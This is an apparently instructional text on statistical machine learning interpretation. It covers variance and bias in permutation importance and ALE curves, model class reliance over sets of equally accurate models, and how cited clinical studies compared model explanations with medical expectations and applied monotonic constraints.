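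## How much the results vary between shuffles, samples and equally accurate models

A permutation importance score changes with each random shuffle, but an ALE curve doesn't, because it involves no shuffling. Both change when computed on different patients. Both can also change when the model does. Training on different patients produces a different model, and using a different random seed can too. Another analyst may also choose a model that predicts equally well but uses the features differently.

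### What common error bars cover

The most common error bar for permutation importance, and the one scikit-learn reports, is the standard deviation over repeated shuffles with one model and one dataset. It measures only the variation due to shuffling. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.010 from a single shuffle and 0.008 from the choice of holdout patients. Averaging 100 shuffles reduces the first to 0.001, but the total uncertainty is still about 0.008.

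Averaging over all pairs of patients, as Fisher and colleagues propose, removes the variation between shuffles entirely. They point out that this average is a type of estimator called a U-statistic. For a model fixed in advance, it is approximately normally distributed in large samples, so an analyst can calculate a confidence interval that accounts for the choice of patients. The bootstrap estimates such an interval by simulation. The analyst draws patients at random with replacement from the holdout set until the sample is the same size as the set, recomputes the score, and repeats this several hundred times.

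| Error bar | Shuffle | Patients used to compute the result | Training patients | Choice among accurate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over shuffles | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bootstrap of holdout patients, same model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Spread over cross-validation folds | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Bootstrap with retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Range over equally accurate models | No | No | No | Yes |

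Cross-validation captures only part of the variation due to which patients are in the training set, because its training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their patients.

A hospital auditing one model already in use needs only the second row, because its model will not change. A researcher who reports that a biomarker matters for predicting a disease also needs to know whether the result would hold with other training patients or another good model.

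### Four components of error in effect curves

For ALE and partial dependence curves, Heiß and colleagues separate the sources of error mathematically. They compare the estimated curve with the one that the true relationship between features and outcome would give. At any value of the feature, the expected squared error is

$$(\text{model bias} + \text{estimation bias})^2 + \text{model variance} + \text{estimation variance}$$

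- **Model bias** is the error that remains after averaging over models trained on many different samples. For example, a model may smooth over a sharp threshold every time.
- **Estimation bias** comes from the way the analyst computes the curve for a given model. ALE has some because its intervals have a finite width and may be empty. Partial dependence has none on holdout data.
- **Model variance** is the variation between curves from models trained on different samples.
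- **Estimation variance** is the variation between curves for the same model when the analyst computes them on different patients.

Every patient contributes to every point of a partial dependence curve, so the estimation variance of each point is proportional to $1/n$ for $n$ patients. Each step of an ALE curve uses only the patients in one interval, so its variance is proportional to $K/n$ when $K$ intervals are equally filled. If the feature has no interactions in the model, every patient in an interval has the same change in prediction, and this part of the variance is zero.

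### Training data, holdout data and cross-validation

Heiß and colleagues then measured these components in simulations with three known functions. The first had an interaction between two features with a correlation of 0.9, the second had several curved effects, and the third was a physics formula for wave interference. Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 records and included two irrelevant features. They fitted boosted trees and generalized additive models, which add up smooth curves for single features and pairs of features. One version of each model was well tuned and another deliberately overfitted. They repeated every combination 30 times with new data and compared three ways of computing the curves:

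1. Train the model on all the records and compute the curve on the same records.
2. Train on 80% of the records and compute the curve on the other 20%.
3. Use five-fold cross-validation, computing a curve on each held-out fold and averaging the five curves.

Computing the curves on the training data added no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. The number of records mattered much more. The table gives the variances for a feature that interacts with another, in boosted trees trained on the second function with 1,250 records.

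| Model | Data for the curve | Partial dependence, total variance | ALE, total variance | ALE, model variance | ALE, estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Training | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Tuned | 20% holdout | 0.028 | 0.094 | 0.020 | 0.074 |
| Tuned | Cross-validation | 0.019 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Overfitted | Training | 0.086 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Overfitted | 20% holdout | 0.112 | 4.66 | 1.52 | 3.14 |
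| Overfitted | Cross-validation | 0.046 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

With the tuned model, using holdout data instead of training data nearly tripled the variance of the ALE curve but raised that of the partial dependence curve by only about 30%. This is partly because the curves had 100 points, which divided the 250 holdout records among 99 intervals. Each interval had only two or three records on average, and about eight would be expected to be empty. An analyst with 250 holdout patients could reduce the problem by using ten intervals.

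Cross-validation reduces model variance because it averages five models, which helps most when the models overfit. Heiß and colleagues consider it a promising choice when an analyst can't rule out overfitting. Each of the five ALE curves still comes from a fifth of the data, so empty intervals remain a problem in small samples. With tuned boosted trees and 1,250 records from the function with correlated features, the mean squared error of the ALE curve for the first feature was 0.016 on training data, 0.032 with cross-validation and 0.047 on holdout data. The averaged curve also describes five models that the hospital doesn't use, whereas an audit of one deployed model needs that model's own curve, including any differences from the other models.

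The simulations used two types of model and at most seven features, so they don't show that using training data is safe for a neural network with hundreds of inputs. For ALE, the figure for estimation variance was sometimes larger than the figure for total variance, which is impossible for the true values, so these figures are imprecise.

Permutation importance is different because overfitting inflates it on training data. A linear regression shows by how much. On training data, a feature's expected importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The fitted coefficient of an irrelevant feature is almost never exactly zero, and if the feature is independent of the others, its expected importance is about

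$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the outcome. With 100 training patients, this is 2% of the noise variance, compared with an average of zero on holdout patients. The bias is small for this simple model, but a flexible model that memorizes more of the noise can have a much larger one. An analyst can therefore reasonably draw an ALE plot from the training data and compute permutation importance for the same model on holdout data.

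### Bootstrap intervals for ALE

An analyst can put a band around an ALE curve by keeping the model fixed and resampling the patients used to draw it. The band covers only estimation variance, so it can be misleadingly narrow. In a model without interactions, every resample gives the same curve apart from a small vertical shift from centring. The band would have almost no width even if the model had been trained on 50 patients and was badly wrong.

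A more informative band also includes retraining:

1. Fix the interval edges using the original data, so that all the curves are comparable.
2. Draw as many patients as in the original data, at random with replacement.
3. Train the model again on this sample, repeating any tuning.
4. Compute the centred ALE curve.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the curves at each edge.

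The band applies to each point separately, so it may contain the whole true curve less than 95% of the time. The analyst also can't use it to judge a difference between two points, such as the rise between a urea of 10 and 20, because errors at neighbouring points are related. The analyst should instead calculate the rise within each resample and take the percentiles of those rises.

Neither band accounts for bias. In the correlated setting with tuned boosted trees and 1,250 records, the first feature's partial dependence curve had a squared error that was only 4% variance. The rest was bias, so a band around that curve would have been narrow and in the wrong place. The ALE curve had a much smaller squared error, and about half of it was variance.

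An analyst who retrains the model on bootstrap samples must compute each retrained model's permutation importance on patients outside its sample. A bootstrap sample contains many patients more than once, so splitting it into training and test sets can put copies of the same patient in both. The importance scores will then have the same bias as scores computed on training data.

### A stability rule in a breast cancer study

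In *Copula Based Fusion of Clinical and Genomic Machine Learning Risk Scores*, Aich, Hewage and Murshed (2025) tested whether importance scores were consistent across folds and shuffles. They predicted death from breast cancer within five years for 1,363 patients, of whom 325 died. A random forest using clinical features had a cross-validated AUC of 0.783, and another using the activity of 489 genes had an AUC of 0.721.

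In each of five folds, they shuffled each feature's values among the held-out patients five times and recorded the fall in AUC each time, which gave 25 estimates per feature. They called a feature stable if the 2.5th percentile of its estimates was above zero and at least 80% of them were positive. With 25 estimates, the first condition requires at least 24 to be positive, so the second has no effect.

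| Clinical feature | Mean fall in AUC | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile | Share positive | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nottingham Prognostic Index | 0.0197 | −0.0016 to 0.0373 | 92% | No |
| Tumour size | 0.0155 | −0.0034 to 0.0343 | 88% | No |
| Age at diagnosis | 0.0133 | 0.0017 to 0.0250 | 96% | Yes |
| Positive lymph nodes | 0.0119 | −0.0023 to 0.0213 | 92% | No |

Age was the only stable clinical feature, although two others had higher average importance. No gene was stable. The gene ranking also depended on the importance measure. The ranking had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ranking by impurity importance, and the two top-20 lists shared eight genes. Aich and colleagues therefore treat the gene rankings as exploratory.

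These results don't show that the other features are unimportant. The percentiles describe single estimates, each from about 273 patients, and the average of all 25 estimates is more precise than any single one. Aich and colleagues warn that the range is not a confidence interval because the estimates are not independent. The five shuffles within a fold use the same model and patients, so the study has closer to five independent observations per feature than 25.

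Masking is also likely, because the clinical model includes both the Nottingham Prognostic Index and the three features it combines: tumour size, lymph node involvement and tumour grade. No other feature duplicates age so closely. The genes overlap too, since a forest with only 25 of them had an AUC of 0.707, almost as high as with all 489. Testing groups of genes might have found stable importance where testing single genes did not.

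### Model class reliance

Retraining one algorithm on new samples shows how much its results vary, but not what a different, equally accurate model would do. Fisher and colleagues address this with the Rashomon set, named after a 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A model $f$ from a chosen class, such as all linear models, belongs to the set if its expected loss exceeds that of a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ by no more than $\epsilon$:

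$$e_{\text{orig}}(f) - e_{\text{orig}}(f_{\text{ref}}) \le \epsilon$$

The reference could be a model already in use, such as an emergency department's flowchart for predicting the severity of injuries. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set:

$$MCR_- = \min_f MR(f) \qquad\text{to}\qquad MCR_+ = \max_f MR(f)$$

where $MR(f)$ is the ratio form of model reliance and $f$ runs over all models in the set.

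The severity model from earlier, $U + C + 0.5A$, shows how wide this range can be. Urea and creatinine have a correlation of 0.9. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true formula is the reference, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05.

| Coefficients of urea and creatinine | Squared error | Importance of urea | Importance of creatinine | Model reliance on urea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
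| 1.5 and 0.5 | 1.05 | 4.35 | 0.55 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 4.35 | 1.5 |

The last two models have almost the highest and lowest reliance on urea among all linear models in the set, so the model class reliance is 1.5 to 5.1. The importance of urea varies eightfold between models that explain 79% and 80% of the variance in severity. If urea and creatinine were independent, the range would be only 2.5 to 3.3, because moving weight from one to the other would reduce accuracy much more.

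Fisher and colleagues explain that if the highest reliance is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, so researchers can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lowest reliance is high, every good model in the class depends on it. When the range is wide, as for urea, researchers can learn little about the feature itself from a single model's importance score. Fisher and colleagues also suggest a version based on conditional importance, which ranges from 0.19 to 0.57 for urea in the example.

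Separate ranges for each feature don't show how the scores are related. Urea and creatinine can each have an importance of 4.35, but not in the same model. *Variable Importance Clouds* (Dong and Rudin, 2020) therefore records the importance of all features together for every model in the Rashomon set, and plots two features at a time. A downward slope, as for urea and creatinine, means that models that rely more on one feature rely less on the other.

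The range depends on $\epsilon$ and the class of models, and it is hard to compute. Fisher and colleagues give exact procedures for linear models and some flexible regressions, but describe the calculation for neural networks as an open problem. The range also doesn't include sampling error. Their finite-sample bounds are too wide to be practical, so they add a bootstrap.

They tested that bootstrap on simulated data with two correlated features and an increasingly curved relationship, using linear models that could not fit the curve. The intervals were meant to contain the true function's reliance in 95% of cases. At moderate curvature, a standard bootstrap with retraining began to fail, while the intervals based on model class reliance still worked but were two to four times as wide. Both methods failed when the curvature was strong. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because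 the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

### Equally accurate models on medical data

*Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (Kobylińska, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2023) reports such differences between models built with data from 101 adults with hemophagocytic lymphohistiocytosis, a rare and often fatal form of extreme inflammation. The models used 19 features to predict six-month survival. The best was a random forest with an AUC of 0.81 on test data, and five other forests and four boosted-tree models had AUCs above 0.77.

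The models that differed most were identified by comparing their partial dependence curves with an index that measures the share of a feature's range over which two curves differ in direction. The index exceeded 50% for platelet count and for activated partial thromboplastin time (APTT), a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The best forest and two boosted-tree models all predicted worse survival at platelet counts below 20 billion per litre, where the risk of bleeding is greatest. Above that level, the forest's curve soon flattened, while the boosted trees' curves kept changing. The boosted trees also predicted survival of 70% to 80% for patients with a normal APTT and below 60% for those with an APTT above 40 seconds, a pattern that was much weaker in the forest.

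A report based only on the most accurate model would have missed the relationship with clotting time, which Kobylińska and colleagues consider medically plausible. With so few patients, an AUC difference of 0.04 is poor evidence that the forest is better. But the index probably exaggerates the disagreement, because it counts a flat stretch of one curve as different from a rising stretch of another, and the curves of tree models have many flat steps. Partial dependence may also have added differences in predictions for combinations of values that no patient had.

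They repeated the comparison on four larger public datasets. Among the three most different models for each dataset, the highest average index for any pair was 0.42 for COVID-19, 0.37 for diabetes, 0.42 for liver disease and 0.19 for heart disease. The diabetes models differed most clearly in how they used age and insulin.

Training on more data can make models agree more on which features matter. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) selected the three best models for each of five public datasets, including one of 4,240 people from the Framingham heart study and one of 768 people from a diabetes study. It retrained the models on samples of increasing size and compared their SHAP importances. The importances varied widely with fewer than 128 people, but the models agreed more as the samples grew. The experiment did not include permutation importance or ALE, so the threshold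 of 128 may not apply to them.

Agreement between three fitted models is also weaker evidence than a narrow range of model class reliance. The range of 1.5 to 5.1 for urea describes the whole population, so collecting more patients would not narrow it as long as $\epsilon$ stayed at 0.05. A larger sample helps by letting researchers detect smaller differences in accuracy and so choose a smaller $\epsilon$. But if two blood tests carry exactly the same information, no number of patients can show which one a model should use.

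## Checking a clinical risk model against medical knowledge

When several models predict equally well but use the features differently, medical knowledge can help researchers choose between them. It can also expose faults that a good AUC hides. To apply it, researchers compare a model's importance ranking and effect curves with what clinicians expect. A complete check has six steps:

1. Several clinicians, working separately and before seeing any results, write down which features they expect to matter, in which direction and beyond which thresholds.
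2. The analyst computes permutation importance on holdout data to find out which features the model's accuracy depends on.
3. The analyst draws ALE plots to show the direction and shape of each effect, both for the features that rank highest and for those that the clinicians expected to rank highest.
4. The clinicians and the analyst look for the cause of each mismatch. It may be a data error, a model error, a care-process effect (a pattern that comes from how staff select, test or treat patients) or a possible finding.
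5. The analyst corrects the model, for example by cleaning the data, removing a feature or forcing a curve to run in one direction.
6. They repeat the check on the corrected model.

Most of the studies below carry out the second and third steps, or something close to them, and then compare the results informally with earlier research.

### Writing down expectations

For a model that predicts death in hospital, the clinicians' list might begin like this:

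| Feature | Expected importance | Expected direction and shape |
|---|---|---|
| Age | High | Rises throughout |
| Blood lactate | High | Rises from about 2 mmol/L |
| Systolic blood pressure | High | Falls up to about 100 mmHg, then roughly flat |
| Serum potassium | Moderate | U-shaped, lowest between about 3.5 and 5 mmol/L |
| Month of birth | None | Flat |

The last row is useful because a curve that ought to be flat can also fail the test.

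People can find a medical explanation for almost any curve once they have seen it. Recording expectations before looking at the curves guards against this confirmation bias, and precise expectations are harder to meet by chance. If a model's curves rose or fell at random, one curve would run in the expected direction half the time, but four curves would all do so only one time in 16.

The effects we should expect also depend on how the researchers chose their patients. In *Machine learning framework to extract the biomarker potential of plasma IgG N-glycans*, Flevaris, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained boosted trees to distinguish people with colorectal cancer from healthy people by the sugar chains on their antibodies. The two groups were similar in age and sex, so neither feature should have helped the model, and the ALE values for both were zero. The researchers take this as a sign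 that the groups were properly balanced.

The study had too few healthy controls over 60, so it added artificial ones made by interpolating between real ones. The AUC was 0.58 without anyone over 60 and 0.77 with the older patients and the artificial controls. The model may have partly learned to tell real people from artificial ones, and flat curves for age and sex do not rule this out.

Many studies rely on a looser comparison. *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*, for example, reports that its model replicated some of the experts' reasoning. The model associated both a long time since the injury and a high proportion of uncompleted exercises with no improvement, and the second association agreed with comments from neuropsychologists. Such comments are useful, but they do not show how often the model contradicted the experts'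 expectations. Qureshi, Noor and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Explainability in action*, where they report permutation importance for random forests on public health datasets only as a description and state that their study involved no validation by clinicians.

### Comparing importance rankings

In *Interpretation of machine learning predictions for patient outcomes in electronic health records*, La Cava, Bauer and colleagues (2019) compared several importance measures with medical expectations. They used data on 899,128 patients of a US health system to predict seven diagnoses: diabetes, diabetes with kidney complications, kidney disease, liver disease, Alzheimer's disease, sleep apnoea and acid reflux. For each disease, they matched patients with controls by sex and age quartile and trained logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees on 147 features. The boosted trees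 were the most accurate, with median AUCs between 0.85 and 0.96 for diagnoses one year ahead.

For diabetes, impurity importance in the boosted trees ranked age and the anion gap highest. Permutation importance for the same trees agreed better with the predictors that La Cava and colleagues expected, which included glucose, BMI and HbA1c, a test of long-term blood sugar. Across all seven diseases, the permutation scores of the random forests and boosted trees were more similar ($R^2$ = 0.95) than their impurity scores ($R^2$ = 0.85). La Cava and colleagues concluded that permutation importance gives the most clinically relevant rankings, as long as the model predicts well.

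The researchers judged clinical relevance themselves, using their own expectations and earlier publications. They describe no panel of clinicians and no rule for what counted as a match. The evidence that a model must predict well to support a clinical interpretation is also weak, because it comes mainly from acid reflux. The forest's most important features for reflux were the anion gap, glucose, ethnicity and triglycerides, although the researchers expected BMI to be the main risk factor. They suggest that the models predicted reflux too poorly for a clinical interpretation. Yet one year ahead, the boosted trees had a median AUC of 0.85 for both reflux and Alzheimer's disease, and the researchers accepted the feature ranking for Alzheimer's.

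Some of the accepted rankings should also be rechecked. For Alzheimer's disease, the top features were age and vitamin B12. Doctors typically order a B12 test to rule out a deficiency as the cause of memory loss, so the feature may reflect an existing suspicion of dementia. Age is a well-known risk factor, but matching by age quartile should have removed much of its predictive value. Age differences within the oldest quartile may explain why it still ranked high.

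A ranking can also miss an expected feature because the model gets the same information from other features. *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction* describes models trained on 570,125 British patients aged 65 or over, about 20% of whom had an emergency hospital admission within a year. Among 63,347 test patients, a logistic regression that sets weak coefficients to zero had an AUC of 0.73, and a random forest had 0.71. The regression's ten most important features included prescriptions for anticoagulants, insulin and vitamin D but no diagnoses. The forest's top ten included dementia and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

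A clinician who expected diagnoses to matter would record a mismatch for the regression. But anticoagulants are a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation, so an anticoagulant prescription may give the model much of the same information as the diagnosis. Shuffling related prescriptions and diagnoses as a group would test this explanation.

Age is more puzzling. SHAP ranked it first by a wide margin in both models, but the researchers do not name it among the top features by permutation importance. This may be because they gave extra weight to admitted patients during training, which can exaggerate the differences between high-risk and low-risk patients. The model would then overstate the risk of many older patients, who tend to have several conditions. Shuffling age would lower some of these overstated risks and so offset part of the loss of accuracy.

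The way analysts prepare laboratory results can create a similar problem. *Early risk assessment for COVID-19 patients from emergency department data* (Heldt, Vizcaychipi and colleagues, 2021) predicted outcomes for 879 patients at two London hospitals. Age was the most important feature overall, while C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and body temperature were less prominent than the researchers had expected.

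The models included each measurement as a minimum, a maximum, an average and a last value. The median stay in the emergency department was only 4.7 hours, so many patients probably had just one blood test, which would make all four values identical. Shuffling one value would then understate the measurement's importance because the model could still use the other three, whereas age appears only once. The analyst would need to shuffle the four values together before concluding that inflammation adds little to the predictions.

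### Comparing directions and shapes

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an interpretable machine learning model to predict complete remission*, used permutation importance and ALE plots to explain models that predict outcomes in acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. They studied 206 children at a hospital in Chongqing, China, of whom 142 (69%) reached complete remission after the first phase of treatment. A random forest predicted remission from seven features recorded at diagnosis. A second random forest used nine features to predict an adverse event, defined as relapse, death or failure to reach remission.

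The AUCs on test data were 0.79 for remission and 0.78 for adverse events. The test set had only about 41 children, and in a sensitivity analysis the median AUCs were 0.72 and 0.71. For remission, the Brier score was 0.19, only slightly better than the 0.21 from predicting the average chance of remission for every child.

The table shows the permutation ranks and the directions of the ALE curves for the continuous features. Blasts are immature cells that multiply in leukaemia.

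| Feature | Rank for remission | Chance of remission as the feature increases | Rank for adverse events | Risk of an adverse event as the feature increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blasts in the blood | 1 | Falls | 1 | Rises |
| Age | 2 | Rises | 4 | Falls |
| Blasts in the bone marrow | 3 | Falls | 6 | Rises |
| Platelet count | 4 | Rises | 2 | Falls |
| Haemoglobin | Not in the model | – | 5 | Falls |
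| White cell count | Not in the model | – | 7 | Rises |

Huang and colleagues describe the effects on remission as "roughly consistent" with earlier studies and with clinicians' perceptions, but they do not explain how they learned what clinicians thought. They discuss earlier evidence for platelets and white cells but not for age, the second most important feature for remission. The directions in the two columns are also not independent evidence, because failure to reach remission counts as an adverse event.

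The platelet curve shows why the expected shape matters as well as the direction. One study that Huang and colleagues cite in support found that patients aged 14 to 60 survived longest with platelet counts between 50 and 120 billion per litre, and less long with lower or higher counts. That implies a hump-shaped curve, but Huang and colleagues report that more platelets are better. Their data can hardly settle the question, because three quarters of the children had counts below 70. The definition of remission may also explain part of the agreement. It requires a platelet count above 80 and fewer than 5% blasts in the bone marrow, so children who are closer to these limits at diagnosis need to improve less to reach them.

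Mutations in the gene TP53 ranked last of the seven features for remission. This does not necessarily contradict the accepted view that they indicate a poor prognosis, because rare features tend to have low permutation importance. Clinicians should therefore state whether they expect a feature to matter for an affected patient or for the accuracy of the whole model.

Plotting both partial dependence and ALE curves can help to check the shape of a feature's effect. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* (Zhang, 2026) shows them side by side for three important features. The study included 421 people aged 60 or over in Nanjing, China, about 68% of whom scored below 26 on a cognitive test. A random forest that used physical activity, body measurements and neighbourhood features had an AUC of 0.95 among 126 holdout participants.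 Zhang ranked the features by SHAP instead of permutation importance. Predicted risk of impairment was lower with more vigorous activity and less sitting, which agrees with published evidence.

Zhang does not discuss how the two kinds of curve differ, and 126 people are too few for a precise comparison. With 20 intervals, each step of an ALE curve uses only about six people, so a difference between the curves could come from noise in the ALE plot or from extrapolation in the partial dependence plot. Using five or six intervals would make the comparison more informative.

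The forest's effect curves probably also understate the differences in risk, even if they have the right direction. Zhang reports a calibration slope of 2.08 for the forest. The slope is the factor by which the model's log-odds must be multiplied to match the observed outcomes, so it should be close to 1. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to the average, although Zhang interprets it as overconfidence.

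Access to public transport was also influential, but it is harder to interpret. The participants came from 15 communities, and Zhang measured each neighbourhood from the centre of the community. Everyone in a community therefore shared the same values, so the forest could have used them to identify the community. Zhang acknowledges that splitting the data by person instead of by community may have made the results too optimistic. Testing the model on communities left out of training would show whether the neighbourhood features are useful in other communities.

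When an ALE plot and a partial dependence plot clearly disagree, medical knowledge may not favour the ALE plot. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* gives an example from a model that classifies breast masses. One feature is a score for bare nuclei, which are cell nuclei without the surrounding material. In the ALE plot, the predicted probability rose sharply at a score of 10, fell at a score of 2 and was similar at all other scores. The partial dependence plot looked very different.

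The study describes the ALE plot as more reliable because the features are probably correlated. Correlation is a good general reason to prefer ALE, but a dip at a single low score has no obvious medical explanation. The analyst should first count the patients with that score, because an estimate based on a few unusual patients could produce the same dip.

Outcomes in surgical models can be rare, which makes importance scores imprecise. Çoban, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation*, studied 807 children who had shock-wave treatment for kidney stones. Steinstrasse is a blockage of the ureter by a column of stone fragments. They used partial dependence plots, ALE plots and permutation importance with 30 shuffles on 122 children from a second hospital, only ten of whom developed a blockage. More shuffles would not remove the imprecision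 that comes from having so few cases. If shuffling moved one affected child from the top of the risk ranking to the bottom, the AUC would fall by 0.1.

Çoban and colleagues note that earlier studies had linked the risk to the stone's size and location and to the patient's age. Their nine selected features included size and age but not location. Location may have been left out because the study excluded children treated for stones in the ureter, so it could vary only within the kidney. Its absence from the model therefore does not contradict the earlier studies.

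### Finding the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch does not reveal its own cause, so the analyst needs further tests:

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data error | The pattern occurs at one site, in one period or at suspicious values | Inspect the original records, units and missing values |
| Model error | The pattern changes when the analyst retrains the model or uses another accurate model | Retrain on resampled patients and compare several models |
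| Care-process effect | The feature or the outcome depends on a decision by staff | Ask staff how they decide, and repeat the analysis with an outcome that does not depend on the decision |
| Possible finding | The pattern remains after the other tests | Look for it in patients from other hospitals |

Suppose clinicians expect a U-shaped curve for potassium, but the model's curve stays flat at high values. The cause could be a data error. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and if they burst in the sample tube, the laboratory reports a high value for a patient whose potassium is normal. Many such samples would make high potassium look harmless. If the curve bends upwards after the analyst removes samples the laboratory marked as damaged, the flat section came from this error.

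The same kind of inspection is needed when predicted risk changes in the wrong direction with a well-understood score. *Interpretive machine learning predicts short-term mortality risk in elderly sepsis patients* reports that predicted mortality rose with the Glasgow Coma Scale score. Higher scores mean that a patient is more alert, so clinicians would expect mortality to fall. Possible causes include a reversed label in the plot and a rule that records a normal score for sedated patients, both of which are easier to check than whether alertness itself raises the risk of death.

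Some data errors cannot be seen in permutation importance scores or ALE plots. In the British hospital admission data, 12 of 211 lists of diagnosis codes matched no patients, including the lists for skin ulcers and tuberculosis. Yet 1,663 patients had prescriptions for tuberculosis drugs. Some of these drugs also treat other infections, but the researchers suspect a systematic fault in the diagnosis codes. A list that matches no patients produces a column of zeros, which always has an importance of zero and has no ALE curve. Only the clinicians' list of expected predictors would prompt someone to ask why such a feature is missing. The researchers removed the empty features before training and recommend further investigation.

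In the same study, missing information on ethnicity was among the most important features of the regression. A clinician would have no biological reason to expect this. The missing data might indicate patients who rarely visit their doctor or practices that keep less complete records. If so, the effect comes from the care process and could disappear when a practice improves its records.

The COVID-19 study contains a clearer example. Heldt and colleagues predicted admission to intensive care, mechanical ventilation and death in the same patients. For each outcome, the table gives the AUC of the boosted trees and the direction of the ALE curve for age.

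| Outcome | Patients with the outcome | AUC | Predicted risk as age increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 129 of 879 | 0.84 | Falls |
| Mechanical ventilation | 62 of 878 | 0.87 | Falls |
| Death in hospital | 193 of 619 | 0.76 | Rises |

The first two curves are more likely to reflect doctors' decisions than the severity of disease. Doctors seem to have chosen younger patients for intensive care more often, perhaps because they expected frail older patients to benefit less. If the curves measured severity, younger patients would be more seriously ill but less likely to die. C-reactive protein and ferritin, two blood markers of severity, showed no clear trend with age. The models may be correct about who receives intensive care but would mislead staff who used them to judge who needs it.

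A second result may have a similar cause. Low levels of deoxyhaemoglobin, haemoglobin that carries no oxygen, predicted ventilation, even though they mean the blood is well supplied with oxygen. A high concentration of oxygen in the air patients breathed also predicted ventilation. Staff give extra oxygen to patients with failing lungs, and this lowers deoxyhaemoglobin, so the blood test may partly reflect the treatment.

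Effects that reflect how staff treat patients can also match clinical expectations. *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* describes curves in which predicted mortality rises with the level of respiratory support, and calls these patterns clinically coherent. They are coherent only because staff give more support to sicker patients. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* lists antibiotics, ventilation and temperature among the top 20 features of a sepsis model, and treats their link to the definitions of sepsis and systemic inflammation as a sign of good interpretability. However, antibiotics may instead show that a doctor had already recognized the infection, which would be a form of data leakage.

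An analyst can retrain the model and compare it with others to separate a model error from a possible finding. For example, the boosted trees of Kobylińska and colleagues linked slow clotting to worse survival, but their best random forest largely did not. The link could be real, or it could be noise that the boosted trees learned.

The best test of such a pattern is to look for it in patients from elsewhere. Earlier results from the same patients provide much weaker support. In the cancer study by Flevaris and colleagues, eight of the 24 sugar measurements had nonzero ALE values, and six of those eight belonged to a group that earlier analyses had linked to colorectal cancer. But those analyses used the same cohort, so any chance pattern could appear in every analysis.

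### Correcting the model and checking again

La Cava et al., Heldt et al., Huang et al. and Zhang do not report changing a model after comparing it with medical knowledge. In the best-known case of researchers acting on a mismatch, a pneumonia model assigned a lower risk of death to patients with asthma. Several recent studies instead build expectations into the model before training.

They do this with monotonic constraints, which force the prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. For a feature $x_j$ that should never lower the risk, the constraint, with the patient's other features held fixed, is

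$$f(x_j',\ \mathbf{x}_{\setminus j}) \ge f(x_j,\ \mathbf{x}_{\setminus j}) \quad\text{whenever}\quad x_j' > x_j$$

Under this constraint, the boosted-tree algorithm rejects any split on the feature that would give patients with higher values a lower prediction. It also limits later splits so that they cannot reverse this order.

*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* applies monotonic constraints to boosted trees that predict kidney injury in intensive care. The constraints prevent higher creatinine, higher urea and larger doses of drugs that raise blood pressure from lowering the predicted risk, and prevent higher urine output from increasing it. One stated aim is to stop noise or missing values from reversing these relationships.

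*Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score* does the same for a points system that measures organ failure. The original score gives more points as each organ gets worse. The new version divides each feature into ranges and chooses a whole number of points for every range. If higher values of a feature are more dangerous, the points must satisfy

$$w_{j,0} \le w_{j,1} \le \dots \le w_{j,k_j-1}$$

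where $w_{j,b}$ is the number of points for range $b$ of feature $j$, and $k_j$ is the number of ranges. The researchers imposed this order because they wanted to preserve the structure of the original score.

To see what a constraint does, suppose 10 of 100 patients with low creatinine die, as do 8 of 50 with medium creatinine and 6 of 50 with high creatinine.

| Creatinine | Patients | Observed risk | Risk with the constraint |
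|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Medium | 50 | 16% | 14% |
| High | 50 | 12% | 14% |

The constraint merges the last two groups. This is a sensible correction if the dip is due to chance, and here the dip would vanish if one death moved from the medium to the high group. But the constraint would also merge the groups if the dip came from mislabelled samples or from especially intensive treatment of patients with high creatinine. Because merging hides the dip without explaining it, the analyst should look for the cause first.

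Accuracy alone may not reveal that a constraint is wrong. In this example, the wrong constraint changes the predictions for half of the patients by 2 percentage points but worsens the Brier score by only 0.0002. The analyst should therefore also compare predicted and observed risks within the affected range, preferably in new patients.

A monotonicity constraint also limits what an ALE plot can test, because every local change in the prediction must now have the required direction or be zero. Once the analyst imposes the constraint, a rising curve for creatinine is no longer evidence about the data and only confirms that the software applied the constraint. The analyst can still test the curve's shape and thresholds, as well as the curves of unconstrained features. For instance, a pattern that the constraint removed from creatinine's curve could reappear in urea's.

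Monotonic constraints are unsuitable for some features. Potassium should have a U-shaped curve, and a constraint would flatten one side of it. In the COVID-19 study, forcing the predicted risk of intensive care admission to rise with age would contradict what the doctors did. The model would predict admissions less accurately and still would not predict medical need. It would be better to train the model on a different outcome.

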